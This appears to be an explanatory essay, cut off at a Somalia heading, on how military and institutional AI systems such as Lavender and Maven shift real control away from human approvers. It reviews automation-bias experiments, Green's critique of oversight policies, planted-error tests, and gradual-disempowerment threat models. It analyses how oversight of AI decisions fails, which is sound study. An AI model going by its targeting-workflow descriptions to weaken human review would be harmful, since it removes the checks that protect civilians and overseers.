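# How AI in war, finance, surveillance and media can concentrate control and make it hard to take back

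## What it means to control a decision, and to lose that control

Armies, banks, police forces, welfare offices and media companies increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to make selections, rankings and decisions that people used to make. In many cases a person still approves the result, and the law or the organisation's rules treat that person as the one who decided. Whether that person also controls the result depends on what the software shows them, how much time they have, and whether anyone in the organisation could change the software or work without it. Control can end up with the few firms or offices that run a system many others rely on. It can also become hard to take back, for instance once those others have let go of the staff who used to do the work.

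In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system for selecting targets in the war in Gaza. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of their account, the software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100, and people with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point. An officer then checked each name. *Lavender Unveiled* (Agenjo, 2024) quotes one officer who spent about 20 seconds on a target, did dozens a day, and looked mainly at whether the target was a man. If so, permission to bomb followed, subject to an examination of the likely harm to civilians. The officer claimed to have had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

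The Israeli army rejects this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, that the software is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its directives require analysts to examine every target independently. The officers are anonymous, and Fortune could not verify what they said. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) treats the two accounts as partly compatible and leaves open what happens after the software's initial analysis. That seems right, because a unit can have a directive to examine each target and still make a habit of 20-second checks. The officers' account is unproven but specific enough to test an idea of control against.

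### Four requirements for control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control from the standpoint of people who want something done, whereas most writing about "loss of control" means losing control of an AI system. In the paper, people have control if they can set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and can reliably achieve them, where a goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, and a lottery winner did not control the draw, because nobody can reliably win lotteries without cheating. The paper leaves the required level of reliability to the context and to whoever sets the goal. This lets the definition apply to both a thermostat and a government, but it also means that people can disagree about whether anyone controls a given system.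 For example, an army might accept a system that picks nine correct targets in ten, while a court might not.

Whoever sets the goal (a person, a company, a state) needs some system for reaching it, which may consist of machines, of people or of both. Chin and colleagues then list four requirements:

- The goal-setter can set plausible goals and reset them when circumstances change.
- The system runs a working control loop, which means that it senses the relevant facts, decides, acts, and then senses again.
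- The system has enough capacity to meet disturbances. The cybernetician Ross Ashby called this "requisite variety". A heater must be strong enough for a blizzard, and a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year is useless however strong the heater.
- The goals of the parts serve the goals of the whole.

The army says its goal is to strike only military targets. By the officers' account, they did not set any goal themselves. Each name reached them already proposed as a target, and they could approve or reject it. The decision closest to setting a goal was the choice of the score above which a person became a candidate, because a lower cut-off makes the list longer and less certain. The officers do not describe having any say in that choice.

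The loop worked badly at the sensing stage. Checking a target's sex catches women whom the software listed by mistake, but not men. According to the officers, the system was right only about 90% of the time. If that rate held across a list of 37,000, about 3,700 people on it were not militants, and the check would have passed every man among them. A loop also needs information about the results of earlier actions, because an officer who never learns which approvals were wrong cannot correct later ones.

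Reviewing three dozen names at 20 seconds each takes twelve minutes, so the officer had the capacity to spend much longer on every name unless other duties filled the rest of the shift. Chin and colleagues separate what a system can do from what it will do in operation, and the shortage here seems to lie in what it will do. Fortune's summary supports this reading, since the officers said they spent only seconds on each person because the list was so long and most people on it were so unimportant. If so, commanders could have restored some of the missing control by ordering slower reviews, though this would have meant fewer targets.

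Chin and colleagues call the goals of two parts aligned when pursuing one helps to achieve the other, misaligned when it endangers the other, and irrelevant when it makes no difference. Confirming that a target is male has almost no bearing on whether he is a fighter. Saving time, the benefit the officer mentions, may well make it harder to find out whether he is one.

The same requirements give a different result under the army's description, in which the analyst consults other intelligence, compares the person with the legal definition of a target, and can reject the name. So the disagreement is about the loop and the capacity, which are matters of fact that review times and rejection records could largely settle.

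It also matters whose control is in question. Chin and colleagues write control as a function *f*(*g*, *s*), which gives "yes" when the system *s* can reliably achieve the goal *g* and "no" otherwise. The same organisation with the same system can have control over one goal but not another, even if one is a sub-goal of the other. Their example is a delivery company that has no say in how a driver steers but still controls whether the parcels arrive. Similarly, an army could control whether it produces many targets quickly but not whether each target is a fighter, and the officer at the screen might control neither. People can lose control of an outcome even if the software doesn't want anything and no one and nothing else gains control.

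### The right to decide and the power to decide

The officer had the right to say no throughout. Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), call the right to decide formal authority and distinguish it from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Whether someone with formal authority also has real authority depends mostly on information. A manager who cannot judge a proposal on its merits can only accept it or do without, so in practice whoever prepared it has decided. Real authority also shifts to the subordinate when the manager is overloaded or the decision is urgent. In Aghion and Tirole's account, the manager gives up some control but gains more initiative from the subordinate.

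*Behavioural feasible set*, a 2026 paper on AI decision support, applies the argument to software. It holds that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers still sign off on the decisions. But the analogy with a subordinate, who has their own interests, can hide the fact that people chose the settings of a program that scores names, including its data, features and cut-off. The effective control that an approver lacks may therefore belong to whoever chose those settings, possibly in another department or company. Nobody may have that control if no one understands what the settings do in combination.

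Even when a person makes the final choice, software can shape it by selecting what they see, ranking the options, and setting the default and the time limit.

Selection is the hardest of these for the decision-maker to notice. An officer given a list reviews only the people on it, so the officer might notice someone wrongly included but not someone wrongly left off. An employer who receives only ten of five hundred applications has the same problem, and in that case the people harmed are the applicants wrongly left out.

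Ranking cases directs a reviewer's attention. If the reviewer has time to read only fifty of two hundred cases, the order determines which hundred and fifty go unread, even though all of them are on the screen. A numerical score influences the reviewer more, because it shows them an answer before they have looked at any evidence.

A default is what happens when the person deciding doesn't object. In the officer's account, a man's name went forward unless there was a reason to stop it. With 20 seconds to look for a reason, few officers would find one.

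Human advisers do all this too. Civil servants choose what reaches a minister's desk, and ministers are still generally considered to be in control of government. *Behavioural feasible set* argues that delegation has always been imperfect, but has rested on the stable premise that the organisation can revise its own boundaries through incentives, monitoring and internal controls. Rival advisers also help, because the side that loses an argument can appeal. An approver who sees one list from one system hears no such appeal unless somebody builds a rival adviser into the process.

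*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) is about research teams, but it states general conditions for meaningful human approval. The approver must be able to inspect the relevant evidence and the objections to it, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation or refer it to someone more senior. Otherwise approval risks becoming a formality, especially under automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence), and the approver may take the blame for outcomes they could not affect. Adding explanations or confidence scores may not solve this, because they have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and machines. In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled military decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans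 can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Machines too fast to correct and too embedded to remove

The worry about time long predates modern AI. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), set it out in *Science*. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the belief that people can always interfere with a machine they have made. He was thinking of programs that learn, such as a checkers program of the time that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play.

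Wiener granted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but argued that they may not understand it in time. If the machine finishes its task before anyone has worked out what it is doing, criticism comes too late to matter, just as a driver may see a wall too late to avoid hitting it. An off switch is not enough either, because a person needs information to know when to use it. Wiener compared the lack of this information to ataxia, a condition in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because they cannot sense their body's position. In his industrial example, the owner of a bottle factory set to maximum output goes bankrupt on unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that people who start a process they cannot interrupt had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they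 want.

The argument fits a machine that acts by itself better than it fits Lavender, where the officers say the strike waited for a human. Speed still mattered there indirectly, because the software could supply names faster than the organisation was willing to review them.

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued that a computer becomes indispensable once an institution has integrated it so thoroughly that removing it would fatally impair the whole. *Eliza's World* (Carr, 2008) quotes the main passage from his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Weizenbaum admitted that this is virtually a tautology, but he used it to remind people that introducing a computer may be an irreversible commitment, even when nobody means it as one. In his account, post-war society could have survived without computers, but governments and businesses adopted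 them so eagerly that society soon took a form that computers had helped to shape and that could not survive without them.

Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine answered by replacing "computer" with "printing" throughout the passage. It still read as true, and Kelly thought it would for writing and the alphabet too. Since literacy had on balance improved people's lives, he concluded that being indispensable and irreversible does not by itself make a technology worrying.

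Kelly's substitution is a good test, and it shows that irreversibility and concentration of control are separate properties. Control is concentrated when a few people or organisations can alter, direct or withdraw what many depend on. Writing is about as irreversible as a technology can be, but it has almost none of this concentration, because no owner can change the alphabet overnight for everyone who uses it or withdraw it from a city.

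Control can be concentrated while people are still able to take it back. Suppose every hospital in a country rents its appointment software from one firm on a monthly contract, but keeps its old booking desk staffed and practiced. With one update, the firm could change the order in which all the country's hospitals see their patients, but any hospital could drop the firm within weeks. If the hospitals closed their booking desks, leaving would be harder even though the contract was still monthly, and the firm could raise its price. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that, even at the largest scale, handing over decisions does not establish a permanent loss while people keep effective decision rights, replacements, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

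### Four questions for judging a case

Anyone judging a particular system needs answers to four questions, and a reassuring answer to one is no substitute for answering the others.

1. Who decides in fact? The name on the approval form settles formal authority only. The evidence for effective control lies in what the approver could see, how long they had, and whether their refusals changed anything.
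2. Who can alter the system? Somebody chose the data, the cut-off score and the default. That person may work for the institution or for a supplier, and the institution may or may not be able to overrule them.
3. What would removal cost? The bill includes lost output, retraining and any disadvantage against rivals who keep their systems. A legal right to cancel is worth little to an institution that cannot do its work the next morning.
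4. Do the cases add up? One office that cannot remove one program has a local problem. Many institutions that rely on the same few suppliers, or that each find it harder to leave because the others have stayed, may have a much larger one. The hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, on which people lose influence over society step by step without any sudden takeover, needs the answer to be yes. It also needs evidence at every step, since, as Sienicki and Sienicki caution, support for one step of such a path does not automatically carry over to the rest.

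## Testing whether a human approver changes the outcome

An organisation that has a person approve every recommendation can check whether the approval changes the outcome. It can record how long reviewers spend on each case, what evidence they have besides the system's own output, how often they reject a recommendation (the override rate), and what happens to them when they do. The most direct test is for a supervisor to slip some recommendations known to be wrong into the ordinary workload and count how many the reviewers catch.

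### One thousand recommendations

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. If nobody reviews them, 10% of what goes ahead is wrong. A reviewer with enough time rejects 60 of the wrong ones and 45 of the right ones. That leaves 895 approvals, of which 40 (4.5%) are wrong. A hurried reviewer also looks at every case but rejects only 10 wrong ones and 9 right ones. That leaves 981 approvals, of which 90 (9.2%) are wrong, barely fewer than with no review.

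A higher override rate doesn't by itself show a better review. The rates here are 10.5% and 1.9%, but a reviewer could reach 10.5% by rejecting 105 of the 1,000 recommendations at random. On average, that reviewer would reject 10.5 wrong recommendations and 94.5 right ones. The 895 approved would include 89.5 wrong ones, the same 10% error rate as before the review.

| | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Override rate | Wrong share of approvals | All mistakes |
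|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0 | 0 | 0% | 10% | 100 |
| Reviewer with time | 60 | 45 | 10.5% | 4.5% | 85 |
| Hurried reviewer | 10 | 9 | 1.9% | 9.2% | 99 |
| Random rejection | 10.5 | 94.5 | 10.5% | 10% | 184 |

Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer rejects, and *f* the share of right ones that the reviewer rejects. The share of approvals that are wrong is *e*(1 − *c*) / [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]. This is lower than *e* only if *c* is greater than *f*. The reviewer with time rejects 60% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones, while random rejection removes 10.5% of each. The override rate, *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*, combines *c* and *f*, so a good review and a useless one can have the same rate.

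Checking only the rejections doesn't help much either. About 57% of the careful reviewer's rejections were justified, against 53% of the hurried reviewer's, so an auditor who read only those cases would think the two reviewers were about equally good. An organisation can still detect poor review from a low override rate if it knows how often the system errs. If the system made 100 wrong recommendations and the reviewer rejected only 19 recommendations in total, the reviewer must have missed at least 81 errors.

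The last column of the table adds the wrong recommendations approved to the right ones rejected. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the careful reviewer cuts the total only from 100 to 85, a much smaller improvement than the drop from 10% to 4.5%. But often one kind is worse. Wrongly approving a strike is worse than wrongly holding one back, while many people would say that wrongly refusing a welfare payment is worse than wrongly approving one.

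### Setting up the test

The share of planted errors that a reviewer catches is an estimate of *c*. The batch also needs recommendations known to be correct, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error. The planted errors should resemble mistakes the system makes, and somebody has to remove them before anyone acts on them. Twenty planted errors are enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 60% of them from one who catches 10%, but too few to distinguish 60% from 50%.

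A reviewer who misses a system's error may have deferred to the system, or the case may have been too hard. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which studies automation bias in pathology, describes a way to tell these apart. The reviewer answers before seeing the system's answer, and the tester counts how often the reviewer changes a correct answer after seeing wrong advice.

Asking for the reviewer's answer before showing the system's probably also makes the review better. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article about research on AI explanations in medicine, clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement became noticeably more likely to defer to it. Asking first keeps at least one piece of evidence independent of the system, but it uses some of the time the system was supposed to save.

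These tests don't show whether approvers notice what the system leaves out. Researchers who study automation bias distinguish errors of commission, where people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, where people fail to act because the system didn't alert them. To test for omission, a supervisor would have to remove a genuine case from the list and see whether anyone noticed.

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, also worry about hurried approval in military operations. *Stuck on Suggestions*, however, reports conflicting experimental results on time pressure and suggests that its effect depends on the task. Review time is therefore better evidence that a real review didn't happen than that one did. Nobody reads a ten-page file in 20 seconds, but a reviewer can spend ten minutes on it and then accept whatever the system recommended.

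Even a little extra work can make an approver less likely to refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations that came with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. An organisation should therefore ask whether managers punish refusals and also count the clicks and forms that a refusal requires.

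### Experiments on automation bias

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds each. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was correct.

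Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

But changing an answer is only a mistake if the advice is wrong. Participants averaged just 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5. People who do little better than guessing have good reason to listen to a well-tested algorithm. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who defers than of how much damage deference does.

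Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured the damage more directly in a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* In May 2025, they gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison covered trials in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye, in which the AI's advice contradicted the participant's first answer. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these trials and the public in 9.0%. Counting only the trials in which the advice was wrong, the rates were an estimated 8.3% and 18.2%.

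Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. They made this mistake much more often than they followed wrong advice. The cadets were also better at judging when to trust advice. They changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the public hardly made a distinction. Kahn and colleagues think that military training may explain the difference but can't prove it, since the two surveys took place three years apart and the cadets already knew more about AI. The cadets were also students answering a 12-minute survey, without the pressure of a commander waiting for the result.

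Experiments with doctors have found stronger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, though no such product existed. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

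This is almost exactly a planted-error test, and even the best group got fewer than half of the planted cases right. A real product would presumably make fewer than 12 errors in 40. That may not help the reviewers, though. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies.

Large language models (LLMs) give advice in fluent prose instead of a score. In a trial from the summer of 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.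 That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, while the group with error-free advice scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases would have been about 28 points lower.

Automation bias may not explain all of that gap. The comparison group had correct advice on every case, so the other doctors missed some useful help in addition to receiving harmful advice. A third group working without AI would have separated the two effects.

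A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether nudges could help doctors catch AI errors. Seventy-two doctors saw ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other kinds of LLM. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light provides a second opinion, but it can only warn of mistakes that the other models don't share.

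Some researchers doubt that automation bias is so general. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that didn't find it all tested experts on tasks from their own field. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check the AI's advice. The radiologists and the Pakistani doctors were experts too, though no real patient depended on their answers.

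Evidence from ordinary clinics is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The researchers could not distinguish notes written by specialists who had the chatbot's help from notes written by those who didn't, which is evidence against specialists copying its output wholesale. But this doesn't show that the specialists would have caught a wrong assessment. Results vary so much with the task and the people that an organisation has to measure how often its own reviewers catch errors, rather than rely on published rates.

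### Green's case against relying on oversight

Many laws and guidelines assume that human approvers catch enough of a machine's errors. Green (2021) examined 41 such documents in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Twenty of them restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

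His first objection is that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask. They struggle to tell good algorithmic advice from bad, and their overrides often make things worse. In several US jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. In the worked example's terms, the override rate was high, but *c* was probably no better than *f*.

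The second objection is that ineffective oversight itself does harm. It reassures the public that a doubtful system is safe, and it shifts blame from those who chose the system to those who operate it. When Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, even though the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks this shift of blame would be a problem even if the oversight worked.

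In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. But a judge's discretion doesn't make the score more accurate. The score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and in those cases the concerns about its accuracy still apply.

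Some European and British guidance treats a decision as fully automated if the reviewer agrees with the system too often. Green objects that a system that needs frequent overrides should be improved or dropped. A more basic weakness is that an office could satisfy the guidance by overriding more of the system's decisions at random.

Green's evidence is stronger against untested oversight than against oversight in general. He acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors, and he says the limit of what better design could achieve is an open empirical question. The designs he thinks are worth testing include asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the tool's recommendation, and requiring a supervisor to approve each override. Requiring that approval would make overriding the tool more work than agreeing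 with it, so it could easily discourage people from correcting errors.

His remedy would require an agency, before using an algorithm for a high-stakes decision, to justify the choice in writing, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and obtain public review and approval. A planted-error test could supply part of that evidence.

### When people and machines do better together

Green's most basic doubt is about institutions that adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check it. The usual reply is that a weaker judge can still improve a stronger one's decisions if the two make different mistakes.

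Human approvers do change the outcome to some extent. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared people and AI models on 3,957 items from six areas relevant to safety. The AI alone was right on 65.3% of the items. Committees of people working without AI help were right on another 12.7% that the AI got wrong, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have been right on 78.0%. None of the methods tested captured this gain consistently, and people with AI assistance corrected fewer of the AI's errors than people without it.

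*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem, with a smaller share of items (8.9%) on which people were right and the AI was wrong. Combining the two raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The method sent items to people when the model was unsure, but the model was about as confident when wrong as when right. AI assistance raised people's accuracy on the low-confidence items from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Most of that improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions, and little came from catching wrong ones.

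The largest body of evidence supports the same conclusion. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. This second comparison is demanding, because an organisation often doesn't know beforehand whether its staff or its software will do better.

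The same team's earlier meta-analysis of 106 experiments, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), found that the effect of combining people and AI depended on which performed better alone. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), combining them improved performance when people outperformed the AI (an effect size of 0.46) and worsened it when the AI outperformed people (−0.54). The newer analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, for example by taking different sub-tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the benefit of dividing the work as a hypothesis, because the experiments that did so may have differed in other ways too.

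Two medical studies differ on whether doctors working with AI do better than AI alone. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) found in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* that groups combining doctors and AI did best. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors scored a median of 76% with an LLM and 74% without, while the LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

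So the reply to Green holds for some arrangements, but having a person approve finished recommendations is probably one of the worst. The reviewer usually sees the system's answer first, gets no indication of which cases need attention, and may be worse at the task than the system.

In some tasks it is better for the human not to intervene. Kahn (2025) points out in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during catapult launches from a carrier, because manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilot monitors the launch and remains responsible. People control such a system mostly by testing it and being able to stop using it.

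If the software is better than its reviewers, they may be more useful checking a sample thoroughly than checking every recommendation briefly. Spending 20 seconds on each of 1,000 recommendations takes about five and a half hours. In the same time, reviewers could spend ten minutes on each of 33 cases chosen at random. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, the sample has about a 97% chance of containing at least one error, and a reviewer with ten minutes has a fair chance of recognising it. Finding an error would give the organisation a reason to correct or withdraw the system, but it would not help people wrongly affected in the other 967 cases unless they could appeal.

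## Warfare: from sensor data to a strike

An air strike can't be reversed on appeal, so someone has to catch any mistake before the aircraft releases its weapon. Armed forces divide the process into collecting data, detecting objects in it, combining the sources, nominating and ranking targets, obtaining legal and command approval, striking, and assessing the result. The US military now does much of this work in the Maven Smart System, software built by the data company Palantir. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone video with AI.

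### What Maven does at each step

Drones and satellites collect far more than people can look at. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day's images from one company's satellites. In 2024, the version of Maven at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, and the number has grown since. People still choose what to collect. In a *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that Maven's teams had met Central Command's requests for commercial data within 24 hours.

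Computer-vision models then search the images and video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts are supposed to confirm or reject each one, but one officer described the work as "Accept. Accept. Accept.", according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

A correct detection can still lead to a wrong strike. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) retells the story of a survivor named Barakat, who said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results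 of a second review. If his account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was about who was in it, which the detection couldn't show.

Maven also puts the sources on one map. Aalok Mehta of CSIS described it to Al-Monitor (2026) as "essentially an overlay". Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, has said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If Maven saves even part of that gathering time, analysts could check each target more thoroughly, or commanders could have them process more targets. Stanley calls Maven a "single-pane-of-glass" for everyone from the operator in the field to the President, with more than 50,000 users. But if an entry on the map is wrong, they all see the same mistake, so a senior officer looking at the same screen isn't an independent check.

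A user turns a detection into a target with a few clicks. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* quotes a demonstration in which Stanley described the steps as "left click, right click, left click". Maven then proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons for the strike, and the user can compare them by time, distance and fuel. The user still decides whether to strike, and the same interface shows information about civilians in the area.

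LLMs now help with this step too. Sean Batir, a former Maven chief technology officer, told Manson that LLMs can find patterns in thousands of detections, help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, and develop possible courses of action. An anonymous official told her that LLMs made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Maven's first LLM was Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon told its contractors to remove in 2026.

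People still give legal and command approval, and they have to judge whether the target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. AI can also advise them. Stanley says AI agents on GenAI.mil, a separate Pentagon platform, provide "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict". After approval, a user can order the strike from within Maven.

The person who carries out a strike may have very little left to decide. A Palantir representative gave the defence publisher Janes an example in which the company's platform sent a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm by releasing the missile. Palantir's UK defence lead told Janes that a human stays in the loop but the military decides how far to automate. The pilot in the example could refuse, but would presumably know little about the target beyond what the message contained.

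After a strike, users assess its effects through the same sensors. Aerial video shows more clearly whether a building was destroyed than who was inside, so commanders also need reports from the ground to learn which approvals were mistakes. Outsiders may have even less information. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* that by early December 2026, US Africa Command had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia that year, but it had stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

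### Scoring people in Gaza

Israel's Lavender system nominates people as targets. The officers who described it said they approved a name in about 20 seconds and that about 10% of the names were wrong. The army rejects their account.

An analyst can check one of Maven's yellow boxes by looking at the picture and seeing whether there is a truck in it, but can't tell from a picture whether a man belongs to an armed group. To check that, the analyst has to go back to the intelligence about him, which may be the same intelligence that produced his score. This takes longer than the twenty seconds that may be enough to confirm a truck.

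An army at war for many months could probably have found the staff to review each name for longer. Approving 37,000 names, the highest total the officers reported, takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each. At ten minutes each, it takes about 6,170 hours, which 26 officers working daily eight-hour shifts could complete in a month.

### A thousand targets in a day

In the first 24 hours of the US war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. In his May statement, Stanley put the total for the war at more than 13,000.

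Stanley says in one place that targeting timelines fell "from days into seconds", and in another that the time to synchronise targeting fell "from weeks to hours". He may be describing different stages, but neither figure measures how long a person spent looking at a target or deciding. A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds, but people may have spent longer on each, because many can work in parallel and planners had probably reviewed many of the opening targets before the war.

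Staffing may be a better guide to how carefully people can review targets. Ten minutes of review for each of 1,000 targets adds up to about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts. A large headquarters could easily manage that, but Maven's supporters also praise it for making headquarters smaller. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The reviews would occupy all 20 for more than a full shift. An army that cuts its staff this far also loses people who might have had time to notice a mistake.

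During the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab and killed at least 175 people, most of them children. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he didn't know enough to assign blame. Common Dreams cites a New York Times report that Pentagon investigators had preliminarily concluded that US forces were responsible, having made a targeting mistake while attacking an adjacent Iranian base that had once included the school building.

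Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) lists the explanations US officials have given the press: outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

These accounts could all be true. If an old record still listed the building as part of the base, the mistake was in the data, and an army using paper maps could have made it too. A recent photograph might have exposed the mistake, and a slower process might have given a warning time to reach whoever approved the strike. Palantir could be right that the software worked as designed, and the pace at which commanders used it could still explain why nobody caught the mistake.

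To choose between the explanations, investigators would need to know who opened the target's file, for how long, and how old the imagery was. Democratic lawmakers asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified the target, according to Common Dreams. Even a company that supplies an AI model may not know how it was used. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision but that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

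Witnesses before Congress gave the warning Oliverio reported, that human approval may not ensure control, on 16 September 2026. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, took evidence from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions. No witness represented the Pentagon or Palantir. The testimony is informed opinion and doesn't measure how often approvers catch mistakes.

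### Somalia before and after Maven

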